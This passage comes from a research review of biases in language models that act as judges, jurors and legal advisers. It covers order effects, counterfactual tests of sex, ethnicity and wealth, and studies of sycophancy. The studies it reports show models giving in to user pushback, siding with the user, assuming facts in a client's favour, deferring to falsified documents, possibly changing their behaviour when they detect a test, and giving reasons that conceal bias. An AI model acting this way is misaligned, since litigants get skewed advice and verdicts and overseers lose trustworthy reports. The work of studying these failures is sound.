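The order of the evidence can affect a model's judgment, as can the order of the arguments. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases. They varied whether the incriminating or the exonerating evidence came first, and whether the model had to give an interim view of guilt before its final decision. Both changes affected GPT-4o's judgments, and the effects on GPT-5.2, a newer model, were similar but smaller. Earlier research found that the same factors influence human judges.

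An extra argument can also hurt the party who makes it. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases and compared their verdicts with and without an emotional speech by the defendant. Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts stayed the same. Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average after the speech. Claude Opus 4.6 chose a more serious verdict 13.7% of the time and a lighter one 7.9% of the time.

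Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research on human jurors, many of whom make up their minds early. The changed verdicts are harder to interpret, because each comparison uses one decision with the speech and one without it, and some pairs would differ anyway. With GPT-5.5, 8.8% of verdicts were lighter with the speech and 9.0% were heavier. Random variation alone would produce a nearly even split like this, so these figures are poor evidence that GPT-5.5 responded to the speeches at all.

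Tests outside law suggest that some position effects come from the model rather than the legal task. Claude Haiku 4.5, which favoured the second party in the legal trials, also favoured the second summary when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare summaries in both orders. Order affected its choice in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent answers to 25.3% of reversed pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), close to its 26% to 27% in the legal trials.

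Position bias also persists in some models newer than most of those that Suttle and Lillis used. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between a piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a deliberate flaw. When a model chose correctly in only one of the two orders, it was often the order that put the sound version first. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects, even though its explanation identified the flaw in 92% of the cases where it succeeded in one order only. If the same thing happens in law, a model that can explain why an argument fails may still accept that argument in the other order.

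## Changing who the parties are and other facts the law ignores

The sentence the law requires does not usually depend on the defendant's sex or savings. A counterfactual test measures whether changing such a fact changes a model's decision.

To test whether a model gives men and women different prison terms, a researcher writes out a case in which the defendant kidnapped someone and attacked the victim with a knife. She includes the sentence "Defendant is male" and asks the model for a prison term in months. She then changes "male" to "female" and asks again in a new conversation, so that the model can't compare the two versions. If it gives the man 60 months and the woman 67, the gap could be ordinary variation between runs, so she repeats both versions and compares the averages. If the gap remains, the defendant's sex affects the sentence in this case, but the effect might be reversed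 in another, so she runs the same test on several hundred more cases. If women get longer sentences on average, the model is biased against them.

All of this assumes that the defendant's sex is legally irrelevant, and someone has to make that judgment for every fact in the test.

### Which facts should not matter

To build JudiFair, a set of altered Chinese criminal judgments, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had to decide in *LLMs on Trial* whether each of 65 attributes should legally affect the outcome. The answer sometimes depended on the offence. A defendant's occupation should not affect a sentence for theft, but it can matter in a bribery case, so they left out crimes committed by officials when testing occupation and education. When testing age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75, because Chinese law treats those groups differently.

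Some of the attributes they kept are debatable, such as whether a primary court or a high court hears the case. Higher courts usually get the more serious cases, so a model given "high court" may infer that the crime was worse than the file suggests. That inference is a mistake here, because the crime is the same in both versions, but it isn't prejudice against anyone. Restrictions on a suspect's freedom before trial raise the same problem, because courts may be more likely to impose them on dangerous people.

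The list also depends on the country. JudiFair includes Communist Party membership and *hukou*, the household registration that ties Chinese citizens to a home district. A test for American courts would need different attributes and a new check of which ones the law allows a judge to consider.

### How JudiFair works

Hu and colleagues started with 1,100 judgments. The 65 attributes have 161 possible values in total; in this test, for example, sex has three and wealth has two. The dataset therefore contains 177,100 case versions (1,100 × 161). Twenty-five of the attributes concern the crime, the defendant or the victim. The other 40 concern the procedure and the people who run the trial, such as the judge's religion and whether the court broadcast the hearing online.

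Each model was prompted to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return the crime, the verdict, the type of punishment and the number of months, without explanation. The 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Most are small or medium-sized, and none is current. The main analysis covers 15 of them at temperature 0.

The first of JudiFair's three measures, inconsistency, is the share of judgments in which the model's output changes when the value of an attribute changes. The median model's inconsistency was 17%, with a range from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B. A change of one month counts as much as a change of ten years. The main experiment also did not repeat identical prompts, so there is no baseline for how often outputs change by chance. At temperature 1, the inconsistency of Amazon's Nova Lite rose from 19% to 84% with the same attributes, so much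 of the measured inconsistency can be random variation.

The second measure is bias, a shift in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues estimated it with a regression for each attribute:

ln(sentence in months + 1) = baseline for the case + effect of the attribute + error

The regression gives each judgment its own baseline, called a fixed effect, which absorbs everything that stays the same across the versions, such as how violent the crime was. A robbery is therefore compared only with other versions of the same robbery. Taking the logarithm of the sentence length turns the effect of the attribute into a percentage. For example, an effect of 0.108 multiplies the sentence by e^0.108, or about 1.11, which adds almost seven months to a five-year term.

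The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, shows whether the model's sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. If the real sentence is 150 months and a model gives men 100 months and women 200, the model is biased but equally inaccurate for both groups.

This measure adds less than it seems to, because the real court sentenced only one version of each defendant, so JudiFair has to compare the male and female versions with the same real sentence. If a model is already too harsh, an extra month for women adds a month to both the bias and the error. The models do seem to have been too harsh. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. An error of more than 100% can only come from a sentence that is too long, since no sentence can be shorter than zero.

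### Which facts changed the sentences

The table converts the logarithmic effects at temperature 0 into percentages. The counts are minimums and include effects that were significant at the 10% level.

| Change to the case | Models that gave longer sentences | Models that gave shorter sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | 6 (by 4–11%) | 3 (by 3–4%) |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | 2 (by 2–4%) | 6 (by 6–13%) |
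| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | 1 (by 8%) | 7 (by 5–12%) |
| Restrictions on the defendant before trial, not none | 7 (by 2–10%) | 1 (by 4%) |
| High court hears the case, not a primary court | 10 (by 2–10%) | 0 |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | 5 (by 6–12%) | 3 (by 5–40%) |

In Hu and colleagues' study, twice as many models gave women longer sentences as gave them shorter ones, and the increases were larger than the reductions. Gemini 1.5 Flash added 11%, while Qwen2.5 72B, the model most lenient toward women, took off about 4%. Hu and colleagues write that the models tend to reproduce the biases of human courts and cite leniency toward women as an example, but these results don't support that example.

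In the first two rows, the six models that gave women longer sentences are the same six that gave ethnic minorities shorter ones. These models may share both biases, but the way the researchers built the two sets of cases might also have contributed to both results. Rebuilding the cases with different wording would help test this.

Court level has the most consistent effect, as we would expect if models had learned that higher courts deal with worse crimes. The most extreme result came from LFM 7B, a small model, which gave 40% shorter sentences when the judge had no savings. No obvious human prejudice would explain this difference.

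Most of the effects are much smaller than the models' general inaccuracy. Seven extra months is a serious injustice to a woman who has to serve them, but a model whose prediction differs from the real sentence by more than five years on average is unfit to sentence anyone.

### Testing many attributes at once

Anyone who tests enough attributes will find some that seem to matter. JudiFair compares 96 values with a reference value, such as "female" with "male", so at the 10% level chance alone would make about ten look significant for each model. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate how likely chance is to produce at least as many significant results as each model had. LFM 40B had 12, which chance could easily produce. The other 14 models had between 19 and 39, far more than expected.

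The calculation treats the 96 comparisons as independent, but some of them share a reference. For instance, the bisexual and homosexual versions of a defendant are both compared with the same heterosexual version. This makes unusually high counts somewhat more likely, but it probably doesn't explain counts of 25 or 30.

Most of these models responded systematically to facts that should not matter, but some of the listed effects may be due to chance. The 15 models had 387 significant results in total, and chance could account for up to 144 of them. The effects of the defendant's sex and wealth are more reliable than most because many of their p values are below 0.01. Weak effects that appear in only one model deserve little confidence.

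Wording is a bigger problem for the test than chance. Each value had only one phrasing, such as "The crime occurred in summer". Qwen2.5 72B gave sentences about 2% longer for summer crimes than for spring ones. It may have learned an association between summer and serious crime, but changing a word near the start of the prompt could also have shifted a number of close decisions in the same direction. JudiFair can't distinguish between these explanations. Using several phrasings of each fact would help, because an effect of the season should persist when the wording changes.

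### How noise can hide a bias

Hu and colleagues found that the more inconsistent models had fewer significant biases. These models weren't necessarily fairer, because a bias counts as significant only if it is large compared with the noise in a model's answers. A bias that would be obvious in a consistent model can therefore go undetected in an inconsistent one.

Suppose two models both give women sentences that are 3% longer on average, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 cases. The gap between the male and female versions of a case has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in the steady model and 80 in the erratic one. The uncertainty in the average gap is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.6 points for the steady model and 2.5 for the erratic one. The 3% gap is almost five times the uncertainty for the steady model but barely larger than it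 for the erratic one, so the researcher will report a clear bias only in the steady model, even though both treat women equally badly on average.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the number of significant biases in the same way, from 39 to 12 for Microsoft's Phi 4 and from 30 to 12 for Qwen2.5 72B. Part of this fall could be a real reduction in bias, because at temperature 0 a model with even a slight preference for the longer of two sentences gives the longer one every time. Averaging many runs of each version of a case at temperature 1 would show how much bias remained.

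The correlation between inconsistency and the number of biases also depends heavily on two models, LFM 40B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which changed their outputs in more than half of the judgments. The correlation is −0.62 with these two models and −0.24 without them, and chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.24 among 13 models. Hu and colleagues also report that more accurate models were more biased, but this result depends on LFM 40B, the least accurate model. Without it, the correlation between a model's error and its number of biases weakens from −0.70 to −0.42 and is no longer significant. They also found that newer models were no fairer than older ones, but the models were released within about a year of each other, which is too short a period to show much of a trend.

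### Sympathetic victims and prestigious defendants

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 for two human biases. The virtuous-victim effect is people's tendency to think better of someone's character after learning that she was a victim. In the halo effect, one impressive quality, such as a prestigious job, influences judgments about unrelated matters. Liu wrote a short story for each test, changed one detail between versions, and aimed for ten usable answers per version from each model.

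In one story, a student named Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either gives it back or breaks it. The accident has no bearing on Lucia's character, but every model rated her more highly when the iPad broke. The increase on a nine-point scale ranged from 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People in an earlier experiment with a similar story raised their ratings by 0.5.

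A second story was about a woman who had been sexually assaulted. In earlier research, people thought less of a victim who had first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn her consent. Liu reports that the models did not penalise her for this. However, only the two ChatGPT models gave usable ratings of both victims, and both gave each victim 9.0. That is the highest possible score, so the ratings can't show a small difference in how the models judge the two victims.

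The halo tests produced larger differences, at least for companies. All five models awarded employees more compensation for discrimination when the employer was prestigious. Four awarded between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much, and Gemini awarded 3.1 times as much, close to the human benchmark of 3. But one of Gemini's awards was $325 million. It must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the ordinary one averaged $24.3 million and totaled only $243 million. Without it, Gemini's ratio falls to about 1.9, within the range of the other models.

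Prestige may also have been legally relevant in this case. A prestigious employer may pay more, so its employees may have lost more, and courts sometimes set damages high enough to punish a rich defendant. Occupation may likewise be relevant in the test where either a doctor or a receptionist stole from patients. DeepSeek gave the doctor about a year more in prison than the receptionist. For three other models the gap was about three months or less, and the doctor did not always get the longer sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. The human benchmark is eight months more for the doctor, which some judges would defend as a penalty for abusing a position of greater trust.

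The last test changed an expert witness's affiliation from Ohio State to Yale and asked how likely a death sentence was on a ten-point scale. The models' average ratings for the two versions differed by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 for people. Since the ratings ranged from 3 to 9, ten runs of each version are too few to show whether differences that small are real. Each test also used only one story, so Liu's results are stronger evidence about these stories than about how the models would treat victims or prestigious defendants in general.

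### Jurors who resemble the defendant

Wu's jury simulation, JuryBench, tests whether verdicts depend on how well the defendant's background suits the juror's politics. Each of its 500 cases has two versions with the same crime and evidence but different defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who breaks it. For example, a poor 37-year-old Black woman in one version is rich and educated in the other. Race and age often stay the same within a pair, so the comparison is a weak test of racial bias.

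Wu gave each juror a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Each defendant has a score on the same scale, showing which side is more likely to sympathise with them. The background fit is the product of the two scores, so a defendant at +3 has a fit of 12 with a juror at +4 and −12 with a juror at −4. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although 20 models, 12 jurors and four versions of each of 500 cases would make 480,000.

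Most of the 20 models softened their verdicts more after the defendant's speech when the fit was better, and none showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The effect was strongest in GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Even before the speech, when the defendant's background was the only difference between the two versions, nearly all the models were more lenient to the stereotypical defendant if the juror's politics matched, and harsher if they clashed. Conservative jurors also chose more serious verdicts than liberal ones.

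This pattern isn't good evidence that the models themselves are biased, even though the models are recent and the pattern is very consistent. The prompt gave each juror a political profile and added, "Your role background may affect your decision," so a model that plays a conservative juror harshly is following its instructions. The experiment does show that describing the decision-maker differently can change the verdict on the same evidence, which matters to any company that gives its legal assistant a personality. It doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would treat the same defendants if a court asked it to be neutral.

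Role-play may also explain some of the strange results in JudiFair. Its prompt includes the line "You are now a judge", and the case file may then describe the presiding judge as having no savings. The model could reasonably take this as a description of the character it is supposed to play.

Wu compared the models with only twelve members of the public, who read 25 of the cases. Nearly all of them placed themselves near the political centre, so their verdicts can't show whether real jurors would favour defendants from their own side as strongly as the simulated jurors did.

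### Irrelevant numbers and details of the setting

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate toward it. Liu cites an experiment on people in which the numbers on a pair of loaded dice moved criminal sentences up or down. A researcher could test a model the same way by adding a number with no legal weight, such as a journalist's guess at the sentence, and checking whether a higher guess leads to a longer term. A prosecutor's requested sentence would be a poor choice because a judge may properly consider it.

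JudiFair's prompt may contain an accidental anchor. It includes a sample answer to show the model the correct format, and that answer is 180 months for intentional homicide. The instructions also mention the 15-year limit for a single crime and the 25-year limit for several. These numbers appear in every version of every case, so they can't explain why a model treats men and women differently. But they may have raised all the sentences, which would fit the models' excessive harshness. Replacing 180 with 18 in the sample answer and rerunning a few hundred cases would test this.

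At least four models also gave sentences 2% to 9% longer when the court broadcast the trial online. Three gave slightly shorter sentences when the crime took place at three in the afternoon instead of nine in the morning. As with the seasons, each detail was phrased only one way, so the wording may explain these differences.

### Labels, names and dialect

JudiFair states each attribute outright, in sentences such as "Defendant is non-binary". Real case files more often contain indirect cues, like a name, an address or a quotation from a police interview. A model may respond differently to these cues than to explicit statements, particularly if its developers trained it to be careful when a prompt mentions a protected group.

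In the 2024 audit *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko used names as indirect cues to race and gender. They asked models including GPT-4 for advice about named people, such as how much to offer them for a car. Names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes. Putting a relevant number in the prompt counteracted the differences, so an anchor can also reduce bias if the number is sensible.

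In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the speaker in hypothetical criminal cases. The models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death, although the prompt never mentioned race. Some models showed this bias even though they produced positive descriptions of Black people when asked directly.

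Both audits tested models that are now outdated, but they still matter because they show that a model can pass a test with explicit labels and fail one with indirect cues. We can't tell from JudiFair and JuryBench whether newer models still have this weakness, because neither uses dialect or the ethnic associations of names. An updated dialect test with full case files would be more informative than another list of labels.

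Explicit labels may also make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. A real Chinese judgment would almost never state the judge's sexual orientation, and some of the text JudiFair adds includes an instruction to believe it over the rest of the file. A model that detected signs of a discrimination test might treat disadvantaged groups more leniently. The shorter sentences for poor and minority defendants fit this explanation, but the longer sentences for women do not. Giving each version in a separate conversation, as Hu and colleagues did, makes a test harder to recognise, and natural cues would make it harder still.

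### Why the written reasons may not reveal the bias

A model that gives a woman 67 months instead of 60 is unlikely to write that it added seven months because of her sex. It can justify the sentence by citing the violence of the attack and the harm to the victim, which are the same in both versions of the case. An appeal judge who reads only the woman's judgment therefore has no reason to suspect bias. Removing the parties' names and sex from the file is one possible remedy, but it may leave cues such as dialect that the model's stated reasons never mention.

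JudiFair can't show how often this happens, because its prompt forbids explanations. Wu asked each simulated juror for about 50 words of reasoning, and some openly cited their background. One played by GPT-5 mini began, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant". But Wu had told the jurors in the prompt that their background might affect them, so their openness may not carry over to a model acting as a neutral judge.

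Other explanations are harder to interpret. A juror whose politics clashed with the defendant's complained that he had "focused heavily on his privileged status rather than genuine remorse". That might be a fair criticism of the speech, but a friendlier juror might never have made it, and the only way to find out is to give one the same speech. Wu also used a second prompt to check that each verdict agreed with its reasons, and generated a new decision if it did not. This makes the explanations more coherent, but a reason can support a verdict without having caused it.

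Researchers could measure disclosure directly by collecting pairs of cases in which changing an attribute reliably changed the verdict, then counting how often the written reasons mention that attribute. Wu quotes examples but does not provide such a count. A defendant who suspects bias can read only her own judgment, while the court or company that runs the model can much more easily rerun the case with the attribute changed.

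## Shifts toward the user's side and under pushback

The director of the recovery programme in the Colorado records case might ask a model whether the statute is constitutional, and mention that her programme is suing. A lawyer for the state might ask the same question about the same facts. If the model tells each that their side should win, one side will spend money on a case it should have settled. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts toward what the user appears to want without a reason that supports the shift.

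A model may adopt the user's account from the start, for instance by treating as fact her belief that news sources already publish the records. Or it may form its own view and drop it when she objects, which is capitulation if she offers no new fact or argument. A related failure is deferring to a document that looks authoritative but is wrong, such as an outdated copy of a statute. This can happen regardless of what the user wants, since the document may come from a search tool.

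*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores siding with the user separately from giving in to pushback. In its running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model breaks one rule if it accepts her suspicion because she is the team lead, and another if it says that nothing proves intent but gives in when she insists. It breaks a third rule, against stubbornness, if it still says that intent is unproven after she produces a message in which the colleague admits to the delay.

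### When a model should take the client's side

Taking the user's side is a fault in a model only when the user asked for an assessment. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) points out that the legal profession expects attorneys to adopt partial perspectives, so a lawyer who asks for an argument in her client's favour should get one. But before she files a brief, she may also need a private memo on her chances of winning, and a memo as one-sided as the brief would be dangerous.

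Many users don't make clear whether they want an assessment of their case or encouragement. A user who asks "Do I have a case?" is asking for an assessment, but a model could treat the question as a request for encouragement. The prompts in a sound test therefore have to state that the user wants to know who should win.

A model can also favour the user without changing its verdict. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* treats selective inclusion and omission of relevant information as the main risk in legal work. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists omission as a form of sycophancy, along with expressing more confidence than the evidence warrants because the user sounds certain. A model could tell both sides in Colorado that the case is close but show each side only the precedents that help that side, and a flip rate would not detect this.

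### Putting the same dispute from each side

The most direct test is to give a model the same dispute twice, with the user on a different side each time. No one seems to have done this with real court cases, but *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) used 60 invented disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritance and custody. Every prompt included an account from each party. The wording of the accounts stayed the same, but the one labelled "my side" in one prompt was labelled "their side" in another. Christian and Mazor also reversed the order of the accounts and averaged the results over the two orders. The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

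Christian and Mazor measured the preference in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks a given side. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, favoured a position by an average of 9.3 logits more when it belonged to the user. In an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, a shift that large would raise the chance of the model siding with that position from about 1% to 99%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, the shift was 16.1 logits, and the model favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them, despite its average shift towards the user.

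These results are strong evidence of bias, because the text of the two accounts stayed the same, but they may exaggerate what a client would experience. The prompt's question, "would you side with me or with them?", sounds more like an appeal to a friend than a request for a legal opinion. Both models also had to answer in one word, without a chance to weigh the accounts first. Repeating the test with current reasoning models and real cases, and asking for the likely judgment, would be more useful to lawyers.

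A test for sycophancy has to present both sides, because a model that agrees with one user may simply hold that view. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often when the user claimed the reverse, so it had a stable preference for books. On other topics, such as cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to 1,591 pairs of posts about personal conflicts from an online forum, counting how often a model tells both people that they were not at fault.

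Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the comparison into a score that needs no correct answer, which makes it suitable for hard cases. They add a sentence to each prompt that nudges the model toward one answer, and then a matching sentence that nudges it away. P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives that answer after the first nudge, and P₋ is the share after the second:

S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

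The constant τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Suppose a model finds for the tenant in 60% of disputes when the user is certain that the tenant is right, and in 30% when the user is certain of the opposite. The score is log₁₀(2), or 0.30. A score of zero means the nudges made no difference overall, and a negative score means the model shifted away from the user's side.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models, two of them from 2026. On moral disputes, average scores ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.13 corresponds to giving an answer roughly 1.3 times as often when the user favours it, and 0.52 to roughly 3.3 times as often. On contested debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly below zero. Nudges that expressed more certainty generally had more effect, and imperative sentences had the most. Some of the effect of imperatives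 may be obedience, since they are close to instructions.

The score can mislead when one answer is rare. A fall from 90% to 60% gives 0.18, while a fall from 31% to 1% gives 1.49, although both are 30 percentage points. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, came from a task in which models chose the better of two texts. The formula allows a score that high only if Mistral never chose the first text when nudged away from it. Choosing it even once in 500 prompts would have limited the score to 2.7 at most. A legal study should therefore publish both percentages as well as the score.

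How a user frames an opinion matters, as well as which side it favors. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on factual questions, with the user's opinion framed in 21 ways. Expressing confidence had a large effect, as did presenting the opinion as shared by the user and the model. Claiming expertise or authority had little effect. If this holds in law, "we agree that the search was illegal" would shift a model's answer more than "I have been a judge for 20 years".

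### Building a case on the client's account

A client rarely gives a model both sides of a dispute. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acting as a lawyer can look beyond the client's account. Its simulated consultations are based on 461 court decisions, 264 from Chinese courts and 197 from American federal courts. For each case, legal experts wrote two versions of the facts: a client-belief view, which contains what the party said, in everyday language, and a court-record view, which contains what the court found.

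Another model plays the client and answers only from the client-belief view. The lawyer model can ask questions for up to ten turns before it submits a legal memo. The lawyer model has no access to the court record, but the experts checked that a lawyer could discover or reasonably infer the problem with each disputed belief from the undisputed facts. A panel of three models then grades the questions and the memo against both views. Human experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of 422 sampled grading decisions.

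Comparing a memo with the court record can show when it has merely put the client's story into legal language. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and everything in its memo had support in the consultation, so checking the memo against the client's statements would have found nothing wrong. But it accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. It scored 10% for handling the facts correctly and zero for the legal issues.

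Kimi K2.6 went further in a case about an online report and a photograph. The client gave short, evasive answers, and the model assumed the missing facts in the client's favour. It treated the report as fabricated and the person in the photograph as identifiable, although the consultation had established neither.

The table gives the main scores for nine of the 26 models. "Facts covered" is the share of facts that the model collected, and "facts resolved" is the share that it corrected, qualified or preserved as the court record required. "Support" measures whether the memo's claims had a basis in the consultation.

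| Model | Facts covered | Facts resolved | Legal issues resolved | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.770 | 0.520 | 0.347 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.730 | 0.489 | 0.358 | 0.868 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.884 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.730 | 0.482 | 0.348 | 0.851 |
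| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

Zhang and colleagues treat high coverage with low resolution as a sign of sycophancy. By that standard, Grok 4.1 Fast looks the most sycophantic of the 26 models. It covered nearly as many facts as GPT-5.5 but resolved far fewer, and more of its claims lacked support. However, the gap between coverage and resolution is a poor measure by itself. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in law, has the smallest gap because it covered so few facts. A model with too little legal knowledge will also fail to correct a client, even if it has no tendency to agree with people.

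The design is also limited because the client's belief about every disputed fact is in some way incomplete or mistaken, so a model that discounted every client's account might do well. Zhang and colleagues could address both problems by rerunning the pay dispute with the employer as the client. If the memo then favoured the employer, the model would be following its client. If it still favoured the worker, the model would have misinterpreted the law or the evidence.

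Clients who challenged the lawyer model did much less damage than those who deferred to it or held back information. The main reason seems to be that quiet clients revealed less, so the result is only mildly reassuring about pushback. The test was not designed to measure whether a model abandons a conclusion when a client objects.

### Meeting an argument for the other side

Suttle and Lillis came closer to testing that in a two-party version of their advocacy experiment. Each judge model first decided a case from the facts and the legal issue alone. It then received an argument for the side it had rejected, written by GPT-5.1, their most persuasive advocate. In one condition, the model received a new prompt with the facts and the argument. In the other, the prompt also included the model's earlier answer, and the argument was presented as the user's reply.

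The table shows how often seven of the 20 configurations changed their decision. The last column gives an estimate of how often two runs without any argument would have differed, calculated as in the table on reversed arguments.

| Judge | Changed, argument only | Changed, own answer shown | Expected from noise alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger allowance | 11% | 55% | 3–6% |
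| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% | 10–18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger allowance | 7% | 10% | 8–15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% | 7–13% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% | 11–20% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 69% | 6–11% |
| Magistral | 86% | 92% | 29–41% |

Suttle and Lillis expected models to stick to an answer they could see, but all four Claude configurations did the opposite, with increases of 31 to 59 percentage points. They attribute this to sycophancy that companies introduce when they train models to be helpful. They add that the problem largely disappears when two parties argue before the model, because there is no single user to agree with.

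Their explanation is plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the same facts and arguments in both versions, so the quality of the arguments can't explain why it changed its answer five times as often in the conversation. In 46% of trials it changed only when it could see its earlier answer, and in 2% only when it could not. The obvious difference is that the user appeared to disagree with it in the conversation.

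Some of the 55% may not have been capitulation. These were hard cases, the model first decided them without arguments from either side, and the user then supplied a real legal argument. A human judge might properly change her mind in some of them. There is no correct rate of change to compare with, so it is even possible that the arguments deserved to succeed in half the cases and the model gave them too little weight in the fresh prompt. The conversation may also have prompted the model to reconsider, which is slightly different from signalling that the user wanted a particular answer. On any of these readings, the outcome depends on something that a judge could not cite as a reason.

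GPT-5.1's greater steadiness is not clearly a virtue either. With low reasoning, it changed its answer in 19% of trials when its earlier answer was not included and in only 6% when it was. Having already given an answer is a weak reason to reject a good argument against it. With medium reasoning, the corresponding rates were 17% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance if the figures come from about 100 trials, as their rounding suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer no more often than noise would produce, so the arguments may have had no effect on it.

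Adding two conditions to the experiment would settle much of this. In the first, the user would object without giving an argument, which would show how often disagreement alone changes the decision. In the second, the prompt would attribute the same argument to opposing counsel and keep the user neutral, which would show whether it matters that the user is the one who disagrees. The experiment also needs repeating with current models, because most of those in the table date from 2025 and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer ones since.

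### Deferring to false documents

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, also use the word sycophancy, but they test deference to documents rather than to a user's opinions or objections. Their benchmark, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Answering them requires knowing which rule applied at a given time.

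Each model answered the questions without documents, with the genuine documents, and with altered ones. Another model had changed details such as the date a rule took effect, its scope, or which rule took priority. The altered documents pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to disregard material that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
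| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With four options, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so six of the seven models did worse than guessing when they read the altered documents. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy was 49 points lower than with no documents. It must have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on about half the questions, although some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Even when Molfetta and colleagues altered only a fifth of the text, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell to 35.7%.

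Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist misleading authority less well, but this trend doesn't hold within a model family. Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B, and the two GPT-OSS models were nearly level. GPT-OSS 120B did score lower than Qwen-3 8B (13.4% against 20.3%), but those models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. On a parallel set of medical questions, GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant model, with 54.8% correct.

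Their index of "citation sycophancy" also makes the trend look steeper than it is. If G is accuracy with genuine documents and M is accuracy with misleading ones, the index is

1 − (G − M) / (1 − M) = (1 − G) / (1 − M)

The right-hand side is the error rate with genuine documents divided by the error rate with misleading ones, and a low value is meant to indicate excessive deference. Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.47 (0.320/0.682) and GPT-OSS 120B scores 0.09 (0.075/0.866). Most of the difference comes from GPT-OSS 120B making about a quarter as many errors with genuine documents, which is a strength.

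It is also unclear how much of this deference is a mistake. A lawyer who received a convincing copy of a regulation with one date changed would probably get the answer wrong too, unless she looked up the official text, which the models could not do. A legal tool should therefore check the documents it relies on against an official source, particularly when a party to the dispute has supplied them.

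These results don't predict how a model will respond to a client's opinion. Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting users' incorrect opinions but no better at recovering from their own errors. A company could therefore choose a model that resists users' incorrect opinions and still find that the model is misled by a false document.

### Where the tendency comes from

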